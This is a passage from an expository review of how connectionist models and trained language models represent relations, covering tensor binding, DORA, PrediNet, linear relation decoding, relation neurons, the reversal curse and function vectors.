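If each vector has k components, an n-place relation needs $k^{n+1}$ binding units, which hold the products. With 16-component vectors, a two-place relation needs 4,096 units and a four-place relation needs just over a million. Storing more facts takes no extra units, because the network adds them into the same ones. But with vectors of 4,096 components, a width common in language models, two-place relations alone would need about 69 billion units.

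Simulations in *Processing Capacity Defined by Relational Complexity* suggest that a network doesn't need all of its binding units. Halford, Wilson and Phillips deleted 93.75% of the binding units from a tensor built for four-place relations, leaving as many as a complete tensor for three-place relations has. The network still reliably distinguished the facts it had stored from other statements. How well it tolerated the deletion depended on the number of stored facts per binding unit, so fewer units can be removed as the network stores more facts.

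Tony Plate's circular convolution compresses the product further. It sums the table's cells along wrapped-around diagonals, so two bound vectors take no more space than one. The retrieved vector is noisy, so a second memory must match it to the nearest known item. Halford, Wilson and Phillips object that this clean-up memory has to hold every instance and may take more space than the compression saves.

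Treating several terms as a unit, which Halford and colleagues call conceptual chunking, can also reduce a larger relation to a smaller one that takes less processing. Speed is distance divided by time, a relation with three places, but a driver can treat "60 kilometres an hour" as a single value. The driver cannot tell from that value alone what happens to speed when the same distance takes half the time, and has to return to the three-place relation to work it out.

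### Binding by timing

LISA, a model of analogy by John Hummel and Keith Holyoak, binds roles to fillers through the timing of activity. The units for a role fire in synchrony with the units for its filler and out of synchrony with every other pair. *A Theory of the Discovery and Predication of Relational Concepts*, by Doumas, Hummel and Sandhofer, describes DORA, a model that changes this scheme so that a role fires just before or after its filler. To represent left-of(paddle, ball), DORA activates the units for the left-hand role, then those for paddle, then those for the right-hand role, then those for ball, and repeats the cycle. For left-of(ball, paddle), the same units fire with paddle and ball exchanged.

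The change from simultaneous to successive firing matters for learning because it lets role and filler use the same set of feature units. If "red" and "ball" are active at the same moment, a network can distinguish role from object only if each has its own set of units. The "red" that is part of a ball's appearance would then share no units with the "red" that the network can apply to other things, so the network could not learn the second from the first.

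Units fire in sequence because those on the same level inhibit each other, so only one is active at a time. Each unit is also paired with an inhibitor that switches it off after a while, which lets the next one fire. Timing also determines which objects are paired when there are several facts. For example, to represent that Fido is bigger than Sara and Bill is bigger than Mary, DORA alternates between "larger, Fido" and "smaller, Sara" several times before it moves to Bill and Mary. If it alternated between "larger, Fido" and "smaller, Mary" instead, the same units would represent Fido as bigger than Mary.

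Timing alone cannot store a fact, because the binding disappears when the units stop firing. For long-term memory, DORA has a dedicated unit for each pair of role and filler, such as "larger, Fido", and another for each complete statement. Doumas and colleagues acknowledge that these units violate the independence of roles and fillers, and consider them necessary for storage but inadequate for binding in working memory. DORA's stored facts are therefore in its connection weights, in a form close to the multiplied keys. An editor could reconnect the units for one statement without changing the rest, but every fact requires extra units.

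Changing the meaning of left-of throughout DORA would be harder. Doumas and colleagues explain that a single unit represents a role in all the statements about one situation, but that each situation has its own units. The game in progress and a remembered game therefore have separate units for left-of. An editor could change these units one by one or change the feature units they share, but other relations may also use those feature units.

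Only a limited number of things can take turns within one cycle. *Processing Capacity Defined by Relational Complexity* reports estimates of four to six for models of this kind. Five would be enough for a relation symbol and four arguments, which fits the evidence that people can process about four variables at once. In a study that Halford and colleagues cite, people's performance fell to chance on problems with five variables. The tensor model explains the same limit by the exponentially growing number of units that must be active together, but this growth does not imply a limit of four in particular. Models based on timing do predict a particular number, though it depends on an estimate of how closely two bursts of firing can follow each other and still count as separate.

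### How DORA learns a relation

A learner sees "larger than" only in particular large and small things. DORA separates the relation from those things in three stages by comparing examples.

DORA starts with objects represented as plain lists of features. When it compares an elephant with a bear, both activate the features they share, so those features become about twice as active as the features that only one of them has. DORA then recruits a new unit and connects it to each feature in proportion to that feature's activity. The new unit responds mainly to "big", but also to "animal", because elephants and bears are both animals. DORA can now attach this unit to the bear as a separate statement, big(bear).

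DORA then compares such statements. Comparing a house with a truck might give a version of "big" that includes "rectangular". When DORA compares this version with the one from the animals, the resulting unit connects to "big" with strength 1 and to "animal" and "rectangular" with strength of about 0.5 each. Further comparisons weaken the connections to irrelevant features. A feature that nearly all the examples share is hard to remove, so a learner who met only big animals would keep "animal" as part of the meaning of "big".

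Finally, DORA links roles into relations. For example, a ball might fill the "higher" role and a paddle the "lower" role in one scene, while different objects fill the same two roles in another. The matching pattern leads DORA to recruit a unit that joins the two roles into the relation "above".

In 2008 the modellers mostly supplied features such as "more" and "less" by hand. The later model of Doumas and colleagues derives them from magnitudes. It represents each object's size by the number of active units, and the units for the two objects compete. The larger size provides more input and always wins first, so the order of firing shows which object is larger. The same circuit works for height, width or position, so "more" means the same thing in each. Doumas and colleagues expect their method to extend to relations such as "chases" or "loves" if all instances of the relation have something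 constant in common, but they concede that finding this constant is the hard part. "Capital of" illustrates the difficulty, because no visible feature distinguishes Paris from Lyon.

Some evidence for learning by comparison comes from children. Mary Jo Rattermann and Dedre Gentner asked children to find a sticker under the object with the same relative size or width as one in the experimenter's row. Another object looked identical to the experimenter's but was the wrong choice. With simple objects, children aged three to four chose by the relation 54% of the time, those aged four to five 62%, and those aged five to six 95%. With richer, more distracting objects, the figures were 32%, 38% and 68%. DORA improved with training, as the children did with age, when Doumas and colleagues stopped its training after 850, 1,500 and 2,500 trials. They chose the stopping points, so the order of improvement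 is better evidence than the match at any one age.

Doumas and colleagues list among the model's limitations that it learns too readily, making comparisons whenever it can and storing all the results. In the worst case, comparing all $t$ stored examples with each other, and then all the results with each other, would produce on the order of $t^4$ new units. Doumas and colleagues answered in 2008 that children compare only a few things, perhaps those that adults call by the same name or point out together.

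### Networks trained to compare objects

The tensor model's vectors and DORA's learning steps were designed by hand. Shanahan, Creswell and colleagues (2019), in *An Explicitly Relational Neural Network Architecture*, built some of the same separation into a network that ordinary training could adjust from start to finish. Their network, PrediNet, takes in an image, divides it into patches and describes each patch by a vector that includes its position. It then has 32 parallel units called heads. Each head uses attention to pick out two objects, with vectors $e_1$ and $e_2$, and computes

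$$D = e_1 W_S - e_2 W_S .$$

The matrix $W_S$ reduces each object to 16 numbers, and $D$ holds the 16 differences between the numbers for a head's two objects. One difference might reflect colour and another shape. All the heads use the same $W_S$ and differ only in which objects they select, so the network applies the same relations to every pair. The output lists each head's differences along with the positions of its two objects.

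PrediNet's relations are only partly explicit in the sense of Doumas and colleagues. Each relation is a column of weights in $W_S$, and no activation pattern represents it separately from the objects being compared. But swapping the two objects reverses the sign of the difference, so the output preserves their order. An editor could change one relation for every pair of objects by changing its column, but the later layers would still treat that relation's values as they did before.

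Shanahan and colleagues tested the network on images of coloured shapes in a three-by-three grid. They trained it with 37 shapes made of five squares, then tested it on shapes made of six squares and on striped squares, in colours it had not seen. The comparison networks differed from it only between the input and output layers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the six-square shapes.

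| Task | Two-layer network | Attention network | PrediNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are two objects the same? | 96.4 | 94.7 | 100 |
| Do two identical objects flank a third? | 98.8 | 89.2 | 99.2 |
| Does the top object recur below, beside two that differ from it? | 84.4 | 54.7 | 95.4 |
| Same or different in colour and in shape? | 55.8 | 88.6 | 94.3 |

On the first two tasks, an ordinary two-layer network did almost as well, so recognising a relation among new shapes did not by itself require PrediNet's design. PrediNet's advantage was clearest on tasks that required several comparisons at once. It was also the only network to score above 90% on every task with both sets of new objects.

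Shanahan and colleagues also tested whether PrediNet's representations could be reused. They trained each network only to recognise two identical objects on either side of a third. They then froze everything except the output layers and retrained those to recognise other patterns, such as two identical objects followed by a different one. PrediNet learned fastest and was the only network to reach 90% accuracy. Its frozen layers must have given the output layers comparisons that the original task did not strictly need.

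Taylor Webb, Jonathan Cohen and colleagues later took the separation further with what they call the relational bottleneck, in which later layers receive only the results of comparisons, not the objects' own features. In a simple version, the network computes the dot product of every pair of object vectors and passes on only these values. Suppose it learns to recognise the pattern "first and third alike, second different". New objects with the same dot products give the later layers identical input, so the network recognises the pattern in them without further training.

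This guarantee requires discarding information. The dot product of paddle and ball equals that of ball and paddle, so it cannot show which is on the left unless the network first transforms the two vectors differently. The later layers also receive information about whether two objects match but not about what the objects are, so the network needs another route back to an object to name it. Both designs suit relations that a comparison can settle, such as "same" or "larger". Comparing unfamiliar names for a country and a city cannot show that one is the other's capital, so a network still has to store such facts somewhere.

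### Choosing which relation to apply

Explicit relations can be used flexibly, but they don't act directly as weights do, so the system needs an extra step, described by Doumas and colleagues, to decide which relation to apply. Applying it can then be simple. In the tensor memory, multiplying the cube of facts by the vector for "capital" and summing over the relation axis leaves an ordinary matrix that turns France into Paris and Italy into Rome. This matrix is the same relation in implicit form, and the network can produce it whenever it is needed. This is a simple case of the designs McClelland pointed to, in which a pattern of activation specifies the weights of another network. However, the cube does not determine when to supply the vector for "capital".

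The choice becomes harder as the number of relations grows. With 20 two-place relations and 10 objects on a screen, there are 1,800 possible statements that one object stands in a particular relation to another. Reinforcement learning let DORA find the useful ones in simple video games. For larger sets of relations, Doumas and colleagues write that they do not yet have a complete solution. Early methods for learning to act on relations scaled poorly with the number of relations. The newer methods that the researchers consider promising start with a large set of ready-made rules and discard those that do not help.

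## How trained language models store relations

In the tensor memory of Halford and colleagues, supplying the vector for "capital" yields a matrix that maps every country to its capital. Nobody builds such a matrix into a language model, but a trained model still gets from France to Paris at some point between processing "France" and predicting the next word. If it does this in the same way for every country, the model in a sense contains the relation.

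### Fitting a matrix to a relation

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, looked for that common computation, mainly in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They took the vector $s$ at the subject's last token in a middle layer, and the vector $o$ from which the model predicts the first token of the object. Many nonlinear layers lie between the two, and together they compute some function $F$. Hernandez and colleagues asked whether one matrix and one offset could replace all of them:

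$$o \approx W s + b$$

They did not train $W$ on correct answers. They derived it from the way the model's output responds to small changes in the subject's vector. The Jacobian $J_i$ of $F$ at a subject $s_i$ is the table of those responses, with one entry for each pair of input and output components. Near $s_i$, the function is roughly $F(s_i) + J_i(s - s_i)$. Averaging this over eight subjects gives

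$$W = \operatorname{mean}_i J_i, \qquad b = \operatorname{mean}_i\,[F(s_i) - J_i s_i].$$

The prompt for each of the eight pairs also listed the other seven, which made the intended relation clear. The resulting matrix underestimated how much the output changes from one subject to another, so Hernandez and colleagues multiplied it by a constant β greater than 1.

Each map's score was its faithfulness, which is how often its top prediction for a new subject matched the model's own. The tests covered 47 relations and counted only facts that the model already got right. Faithfulness exceeded 60% for almost half of the relations. For "CEO of a company", no linear method got above 6%, although GPT-J correctly named the CEOs of 69 companies. The relations with the lowest faithfulness mostly had people or companies as their answers.

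A map could match the model's answers without resembling anything the model does. To check this, Hernandez and colleagues ran the maps backwards. GPT-J completes "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet". They took $o'$ from a guitarist, computed the change to Miles Davis's vector that should turn the output into $o'$, and made that change while the model was running:

$$\Delta s = W^{-1}(o' - o)$$

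In practice, the edit used an approximate inverse that ignores the matrix's weakest directions. An edit counted as successful if "guitar" became the top prediction. Edits succeeded more often for relations with more faithful maps (the correlation across relations was 0.84). So for many relations, the map describes something that affects the model's answers. But the edit changes an activation and leaves the weights unchanged.

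### Poor maps and poor measurements

A low score may result from the method itself, because the Jacobian describes small changes and two musicians' vectors differ by a lot. Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, therefore trained a linear probe directly. They gave the probe only the model's vector for a sentence and trained it to predict the probabilities that the model gives to each permitted answer when it also receives a question about the sentence. Training minimised the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

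They asked Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, open models from Meta and Google, about a sentence's language, its tense, whether it was subjective, and whether it was true. They used F1, which is 1 for perfect agreement, to measure how well each method's predictions matched the model's own top answers. The probe scored 0.98 on language for Llama but 0.62 for Gemma, and at least 0.90 on tense and truth for both. Jacobian maps came close to the probe only on truth, so they miss some linear structure. These results don't show that the relation between companies and CEOs is linear, because the questions had between two and 20 permitted answers, while a CEO's name could be almost anything.

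The probe also shows that a linear map can reproduce a model's mistakes. Llama did slightly worse at judging subjectivity than always choosing the most common label would have, yet the probe predicted Llama's answers with an F1 of 0.88.

Linearity also varies with the type of relation. In *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces*, Nedumpozhimana, Kelleher and Thekkekara (2026) tested 40 relations in three older or smaller models (GloVe, RoBERTa and ModernBERT). For each relation, they joined the vectors of the two words in a pair end to end and looked for a matrix that sends every related pair to zero and every unrelated pair away from zero. The average error was zero for relations between word forms, 0.45–0.47 for encyclopedic relations such as country and language, and 0.81–0.92 for lexical relations such as part and whole.

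The zeros are less impressive than they look. With one or two hundred one-to-one pairs and vectors of 300 components or more, a matrix of this kind exists for almost any set of vectors, including random ones. And at least some of the error elsewhere comes from the same algebra that prevented a clean edit of the four facts about France and Italy. Suppose the matrix sends (India, Hindi), (India, English) and (Britain, English) to zero. Then it must also send (Britain, Hindi) to zero, because

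$$(\text{Britain, Hindi}) = (\text{Britain, English}) + (\text{India, Hindi}) - (\text{India, English}).$$

So a test like this can fail when items on both sides of a relation have several partners, no matter how well the model stores the relation.

### Maps that serve several relations

In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) trained a map for each of the 47 relations and applied it to the subjects of all the others. A map that captured its own relation should fail on those subjects. Most maps did best on their own relation, but several scored above 0.7 on a different one.

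To see why, they put together 79 relations with deliberate overlaps. The maps from occupations, university degrees and character traits to the gender people associate with them were interchangeable, each scoring about 0.65 on the others' subjects. The occupation map scored higher on traits than the trait map did. Some overlaps had nothing to do with meaning. A map that gives a word's first letter also did well at turning adjectives into superlatives, probably because many superlatives begin with the same token as the adjective.

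Christ and colleagues conclude that these maps extract broad properties, such as gender or country, rather than particular relations. If the model's own computation works that way, it would be hard to change a single relation without affecting others. Altering how a model gets from a dish to its country of origin could also alter how it gets from a landmark to its country.

The overlap makes the maps easy to compress. Stored separately, the 47 maps for GPT-J take about 788 million numbers. Christ and colleagues replaced them with a small three-way tensor that takes a vector for the relation and returns a matrix, much as the cube of Halford and colleagues does. With fewer than a million numbers, the tensor beat the Jacobian maps, which had a mean faithfulness of 0.41 when scored against the correct answers. But this mostly shows how compactly one can store facts used in training. On new subjects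 in the larger collection, the tensor averaged 0.42, compared with 0.30 for always guessing the most common answer.

The tensor could also produce a map for a relation that was not in its training data, given a vector for that relation. For ordinary relations, this worked only when training had included a near-duplicate. But after training on arithmetic operations such as "plus 6" and "times 9", the tensor produced maps for unseen operations that were right 96% of the time. Christ and colleagues do not explain this difference. One possible reason is that "plus 7" lies between "plus 6" and "plus 8", while "capital of" has no comparable neighbours.

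### Answers that the subject already carries

In Olmo-3-7B, a fully open model, the map for a country's capital agrees with the model 87.5% of the time and the map for a person's father 7.5% of the time. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) asked in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability without the Relation* whether they could predict such differences without using the relation. They put each subject into the neutral prompt "… is known for", computed averaged Jacobians there, and used them to turn the subject's vector into a ranking of possible next words. Then they checked how high this ranking placed the answer the model gives when asked about the relation.

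Across 28 relations, this score had a rank correlation of 0.74 with faithfulness (1 would mean identical rankings). This suggests that the capital map works largely because France's vector already makes Paris prominent. A person's vector rarely makes their father's name prominent.

An earlier experiment by Hernandez and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They gave GPT-J prompts that stated a falsehood twice, for example that the capital of England is Oslo, and then began the sentence again. GPT-J gave the true answer 2% of the time. When they applied the relation's map to the subject's vector in the same prompts, the true answer ranked first 54% of the time, so the vector evidently still encoded it.

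The correlation of 0.74 is the highest that Rohweder and colleagues report for this score among seven models; the lowest is 0.43, for GPT-J. In Qwen3-8B, the correlation ranged from 0.24 to 0.73 depending on the wording of the neutral prompt, and decoding the subject's vector with the model's output layer gave a higher correlation, 0.79. The prediction fails for relations with very few or very many possible answers. For example, a map can get someone's gender right by choosing between two words, even though people are not "known for" their gender.

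Scoring only the first token also inflates the scores for some relations. When Olmo was asked for a person's university, it began its answer with "University" for 54 of 91 people. A map that returns this word matches the model's first token without identifying any university.

In the maps $\beta W s + b$, only the subject term $\beta W s$ depends on which subject is in the prompt. Rohweder and colleagues then combined the offset $b$ from one relation with the subject term from another, using 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city and 24 athletes. The table shows how many answers were right for the relation that supplied the offset.

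| Relation supplying the offset | Subjects | Its own subject term | The paired relation's subject term | Subject term from the neutral prompt | Offset alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 22 | 12 | 12 | 7 | 0 |
| Largest city | 22 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Position in sport | 24 | 19 | 21 | 18 | 7 |
| Sport | 24 | 22 | 21 | 21 | 6 |

The capital map got as many capitals right with the largest-city matrix as with its own. So the matrix is largely interchangeable within each pair of relations, and the offset determines which relation the map computes. The evidence is thin, since it covers only two pairs and the complete map gets just 12 of 22 capitals right, although the model itself gets all 22 right. The offset also comes from prompts that ask about capitals, so it reflects how the model responds to the question, which may not show where the model stores the answers.

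### A selector in place of a lookup table

In the small networks of Ravfogel and colleagues, each subject's vector blends several answers, and the feed-forward part picks one out. If full-sized models work the same way, that would explain why a subject's vector contains its answers in those models too. Ravfogel and colleagues also proved that such a network can exist, by constructing one in which each subject's vector has a separate block for each relation.

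A toy version shows how the selection can work. Suppose the code for Paris is (1, 0, 1) and the code for French is (0, 1, 1), so France's vector is (1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1), with the capital in the first block and the language in the second. A question about the capital subtracts 1 from every component outside the capital block. The nonlinear function then replaces negative numbers with zero, which leaves (1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0), the code for Paris followed by zeros. A question about the language subtracts 1 from each component of the capital block instead, which leaves the code for French. The same few units do this for every country, so they need no information about France.

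For $N$ subjects and $R$ relations, the construction needs vectors whose length grows only as $R \log N$. In the experiments, vectors of 128 components were enough to store 65,536 facts (16 relations for each of 4,096 subjects). When Ravfogel and colleagues froze the subjects' vectors at random values, so that the other weights had to store the facts, the network needed 512 components.

In networks that were too small, with 24 to 48 components, 78–84% of the errors were correct answers to a different question about the same subject, such as "French" for the capital of France. Chance would produce 0.37%. At similar accuracy, these errors made up 84% of the total in a network with learned vectors and 39% in one with frozen vectors. Counting them could help show which mechanism a full-sized model uses, but Ravfogel and colleagues left that for future work.

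Their evidence from real models is only correlational. It includes linear probes on five language models, which show how much the layers add to a subject's vector. The probes were scored by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right answer always ranks first and 0.5 if it always ranks second. For facts about people, the score was 0.44 on the initial word vectors and 0.69 at the best layer.

If a full-sized model selected answers this way, some changes to a relation would be easy and others would take a lot of work. Suppose each country's vector has one block for its capital and another for its largest city. An editor could redefine "capital" as the largest city, for every country at once, by making the word select the largest-city block. But if no block held the new answers, the editor would have to rewrite every country's vector.

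A selector can also only return what the vector contains. Answering "Who is the mother of the wife of x?" requires a fact about x's wife, which x's own vector may not contain. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that answering a chain of $k$ such questions in one pass requires either vectors whose size grows with $R^k$ or far more facts stored in the other weights. The network avoids this difficulty if it first writes down the wife's name, because it can then look up her vector and select again.

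### Neurons that respond to a relation

A selector's output has to depend on which relation the question is about, so some units should respond to the relation regardless of the subject. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, found candidates in two Llama-2 models. For each of 12 relations, they ranked the feed-forward neurons by how well their activity distinguished prompts about that relation from prompts about others. They then set the output of the top 3,000 neurons to zero (the smaller model has about 836,000) and tested 50 facts about subjects not used to choose the neurons.

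Accuracy fell for most relations, while switching off 3,000 random neurons made little difference. The test facts were new, so the neurons cannot simply be storing individual facts. Accuracy usually fell in other languages too, so if the neurons are detecting the wording of the English prompts, which was the same in both sets, that is at most part of the explanation.

This fits the idea of a selector reasonably well, though switching off a relation's neurons almost never reduced accuracy to zero. Switching off 50 neurons cut accuracy on a star's constellation from 80% to 50%, but accuracy on a person's occupation was still about 20% after 50,000 were switched off. Relations also share neurons, with 2,053 of the 3,000 for "father of" also among the 3,000 for "mother of". Switching off the neurons for an athlete's sport also damaged answers about playing position, but not the other way round.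 Sometimes switching off one relation's neurons improved accuracy on another. Liu and colleagues only switched neurons off, which weakens a relation. Giving a relation a new meaning is much harder, and their results don't show that changing these neurons could do it.

### Relations held in an arrangement

Icy water is at about 1 °C and boiling water is at 100 °C. A model could represent this relation as a single direction in its vector space that leads from each kind of water to its temperature. Alternatively, it could arrange the water vectors and the temperature vectors in matching patterns, with no common direction between them. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (Cowley, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence for the matching patterns.

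Researchers made a vector for each concept by averaging a model's activations on texts that express it and subtracting the average on texts that do not. No text mentioned both water and numerical temperatures. They then computed "moves", the differences between two vectors in the same domain (water or temperature). The move from icy to boiling water, for example, corresponds to the move from 1 to 100 °C. They measured how similar each move was to every other move in its domain, then compared the two sets of similarities by rank.

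In Gemma-2-2B, the patterns of water and temperature moves resembled each other, with a rank correlation of 0.62 for 49 moves among 18 water words. Shuffling the labels gave an average correlation of 0.31, and only 5% of shuffles exceeded 0.41. The shuffled average is above zero because two moves that share an endpoint are similar under any labelling. However, matching water and temperature moves pointed in almost unrelated directions, with an average cosine of 0.07.

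Cowley and colleagues found similar agreement between the two sides of three metaphors, which treat arguments as war, ideas as food and importance as size. The results for water and for the metaphors also held in two models with 32 billion parameters. The evidence for the food metaphor is weaker, because in one layer of Gemma the result was no longer significant after they removed a single vector that had failed to steer the model. Doctor, patient and clinic should match lawyer, client and law firm, but only two of ten pairs of professions aligned better than chance. That may be because all the professions' vectors are already so similar that other resemblances obscure the pattern.

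Nobody has shown that a model uses such an arrangement when it answers a question. If it does, the relation would be hard to edit, because a relation held in the arrangement of many vectors has no single direction to strengthen, reverse or remove. Shifting one item's vector also changes its relation to every other item. One of the scales that Cowley and colleagues used has seven steps, from icy to boiling water, which makes 21 moves and 210 comparisons between moves. Shifting the vector for boiling water changes six of the moves and therefore 105 of the comparisons. The same vector presumably also belongs to patterns unrelated to temperature, which would change as well.

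A model may also store "water boils at 100 °C" as an ordinary association, which can be edited, but changing that association could leave the arrangement as it was.

### Knowledge that works in one direction

In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported that language models often cannot reverse facts learned in training, a failure they named the reversal curse. For example, a model trained on the invented fact that Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time* may be unable to say who directed *A Journey Through Time*.

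*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) defines the reversal curse by a relation and its valid inverse, such as "directed" and "was directed by". This is more precise than the usual summary, that a model which learns "A is B" does not learn "B is A", because swapping the terms can produce nonsense. For example, a model that learns "Paris is a city" should not conclude that a city is Paris.

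A matrix memory has the same limitation, although it contains the information needed to answer the reverse question. If the values in Kohonen's matrix have length 1 and are at right angles, multiplying the vector for Paris by the transposed matrix (with rows and columns exchanged) returns the key for France's capital. But a network's layer multiplies only by the original matrix.

Researchers disagree about what causes the reversal curse in language models. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) reviews earlier explanations, including an asymmetry that training produces in the weights, a bias in how models recall facts, and entangled representations of concepts. It also reports that adding certain regularising examples to the training data allows even a one-layer transformer to answer reversed questions. If so, the curse comes from how models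 are usually trained rather than from the transformer architecture.

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested what training has to include for a model to recall facts in reverse. In their cleanest experiment, a small model learned 20 relations among 1,000 invented entities. It was trained on nearly every fact in both directions, which gave it ample evidence that the relations could be reversed, but on 200 facts only in the forward direction. After ordinary training to predict the next word, it got almost none of those 200 right in reverse.

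Two other training methods did much better. One hides words anywhere in a sentence and trains the model to predict them from the words on both sides. The other keeps next-word prediction but puts a copy of the sentence, with some words blanked out, before the complete sentence. The model can then use the second name in the copy to predict the first name in the complete sentence. The table gives the percentage of reversed questions that models trained with each method answered correctly.

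| Material | Filling in hidden words | Next word, after a blanked-out copy | Either method, if the first name is never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented entities and relations | 100 | 99.5 | 0 |
| Comparisons between nonsense words | 60.2 | 16.7 | 0 |
| Fictional celebrities | 86.4 | 45.0 | 0 |

In the tests with nonsense words and celebrities, the two methods also used different models, so the difference between their results may not come from the training. The last column, which is more informative, shows that a model that never had to predict the first name from the second could not do so later, however else it was trained.

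Coda-Forno and colleagues then examined whether the successful models used a single representation of each fact for both directions. The activations for a forward question and its reverse were far apart. A linear classifier also had trouble telling the step from a fact to its reverse apart from the step to certain other facts. They conclude that the models probably store two separate entries for each fact. The classifier test found no sign of a general operation for reversing a fact, though it would miss a systematic nonlinear link between the two entries.

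The curse applies to facts stored in the weights, and models handle facts in the prompt much more flexibly. The curse is easy to overlook for well-known facts because ordinary text states them in both directions, and a model can learn each direction separately. To make Lyon the capital of France in both directions, an editor would then have to find and change two entries, whereas the tensor memory needed only one change.

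## Relation vectors that can be extracted, moved and combined

A model that cannot reverse a fact stored in its weights may still use the relation flexibly while it processes a prompt. Its activations can include a state that represents "capital of" but not any particular country. Researchers have copied such states from one run of a model into another, where they make the model apply the same relation to a different subject. A state that does this is a relation vector. Nobody designed these vectors into language models, so they are the best evidence that ordinary training can produce something like an explicit relation.

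### Moving a relation between prompts

In *Locating and Extracting Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, Wang, Whyte and Xu (2024) first identified where a model's activations depend on the relation and where they depend on the subject. They gave Mistral-7B-Instruct prompts such as "Given banana, the color of this fruit is" and added noise to the vectors for "banana", which made the right answer less probable. They then restored the activation vector at one position and layer at a time and measured how much of the lost probability returned. They repeated the procedure with noise added to the vectors for the relation words.

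The last position matters most, because the model predicts the next word from it. Restoring the vector at that position made no difference in the first few layers. From about layer 4 to layer 15, it repaired the damage from noise in the relation but not from noise in the subject. From layer 16 onwards, it helped with both.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the middle layers hold only the relation by copying vectors from one prompt into another. Suppose the first prompt asks for the capital of Italy and the second for the currency of France. They would copy the last-position vectors from the first prompt into the second, from the lowest layer up to a chosen layer. The model should then answer "Paris" if the copied vectors carry only the relation, or "Rome" if they also carry Italy.

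Both outcomes occurred, depending on the layer where the copying stopped. When it stopped between layers 9 and 17, the model gave the "Paris" kind of answer 82–91% of the time across ten relations, and the "Rome" kind 3–9% of the time. When it stopped between layers 18 and 32, the model gave the "Paris" kind 2–6% of the time and the "Rome" kind 87–98%. In the middle layers, then, the last position holds a relation that has not yet been combined with its subject, as would be expected if later layers use the relation to select an answer from the subject's vector.

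The same vectors could also replace the relation in a question. When Wang and colleagues inserted the vector for "capital" into questions such as "What is the currency of Germany?", the model named the capital 86.5% of the time. Inserting the vector for "CEO" worked about 80% of the time for companies whose CEOs the model knew. Linear maps had almost completely failed for the CEO relation, so a single vector can apparently make a model apply a relation even when no single matrix can approximate it.

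Wang and colleagues also tried adding a sentence to the prompt, such as "Actually, I am asking the capital city", and report that this worked only 15.8% of the time for capitals. A chat model should handle such a simple correction, so the low score may reflect the wording or the scoring more than the advantages of vectors.

The relation cannot always be separated cleanly from the subject. When the prompt named the relation before the subject, as in "Tell me that the capital of France is", the relation's influence still appeared first, but by a smaller margin. For grammatical relations, such as a verb and its past tense, the subject's influence appeared first, so no layer contained the relation alone.

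### Function vectors

A prompt can convey a relation without naming it. Given "hot: cold, big: small, clean:", a language model will usually continue with "dirty", an ability called in-context learning. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for the parts of the model that carry the relation from the examples to the last position. They focused on attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention part of each layer.

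They began by averaging each head's output at the last position over many prompts for the same task. Then they shuffled the answers in the prompts, so that the examples no longer followed any relation, and replaced one head's output with its average from the intact prompts. The resulting rise in the probability of the right answer measured that head's influence. In GPT-J, they kept the ten most influential of the 448 heads. The function vector for a task $t$ is the sum of those heads' average outputs:

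$$v_t = \sum_{h \in A} \bar{a}_h^{\,t}$$

where $A$ is the set of chosen heads.

Todd and colleagues added this vector to the last position of prompts that contained no examples, about a third of the way through the model's layers. Average accuracy on six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in the largest Llama 2 model. For capitals, GPT-J reached 83.2%. These scores cover only questions the model could answer after seeing ten examples. The vector also worked in the middle of ordinary prose. Without the vector, GPT-J continued "When you think of Netherlands," with tulips, windmills and cheese, but with the country–capital vector it continued with Amsterdam.

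A function vector triggers a computation in the layers above it, rather than simply shifting a word's vector to the answer's vector. If shifting were enough, adding the same $v$ would turn "hot" into "cold" and "cold" into "hot", so $2v$ would have to be zero. In line with this, the vector had little effect when Todd and colleagues added it near the top of the model, where few layers were left.

The country–capital vector may simply make the names of capitals more likely. Converted directly into words, it gives Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London and Madrid. Todd and colleagues tested this explanation by building substitute vectors that favoured the same top 100 words as the real ones. The substitute for capitals scored 58.1%, so this could explain a good part of that vector's effect. The substitute for antonyms scored only 4.8%, against 48.2% for the real vector, so it explains very little of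 the antonym vector's effect.

The method does not work in every model. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that function vectors failed to make Gemma 3 models perform the task when the prompt contained no examples.

### Relations that have no vector of their own

If vectors stand for relations, it might be possible to make a new relation by arithmetic. Todd and colleagues used tasks in which the model reads a list of countries and returns the first, the last, or the capital of the first. They then computed a vector for a fourth task, returning the capital of the last country:

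$$v_{\text{last capital}} = v_{\text{first capital}} + v_{\text{last copy}} - v_{\text{first copy}}$$

In GPT-J, this vector gave 60% accuracy, compared with 15% for a function vector extracted for the task in the usual way and 32% for showing the model ten examples. The same arithmetic failed for translating the last word into French, with 6% accuracy compared with 45% for ten examples. Todd and colleagues suggest that the arithmetic works when the model chooses a word and transforms it in separate steps.

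Fu, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations*, applied the idea to models that take both images and text. Each picture had one object near the centre, four others above, below, left and right of it, and a sixth as a distraction. Each prompt contained four example pictures, with the names of the central object and the object in the chosen relation to it. A fifth picture followed with only the central object named, and the model had to name the related object. To find the influential heads, Fu and colleagues compared these prompts with ones in which the four examples showed four different relations. They summed the average outputs of the top ten heads for each relation and added the result at the last position in a middle layer.

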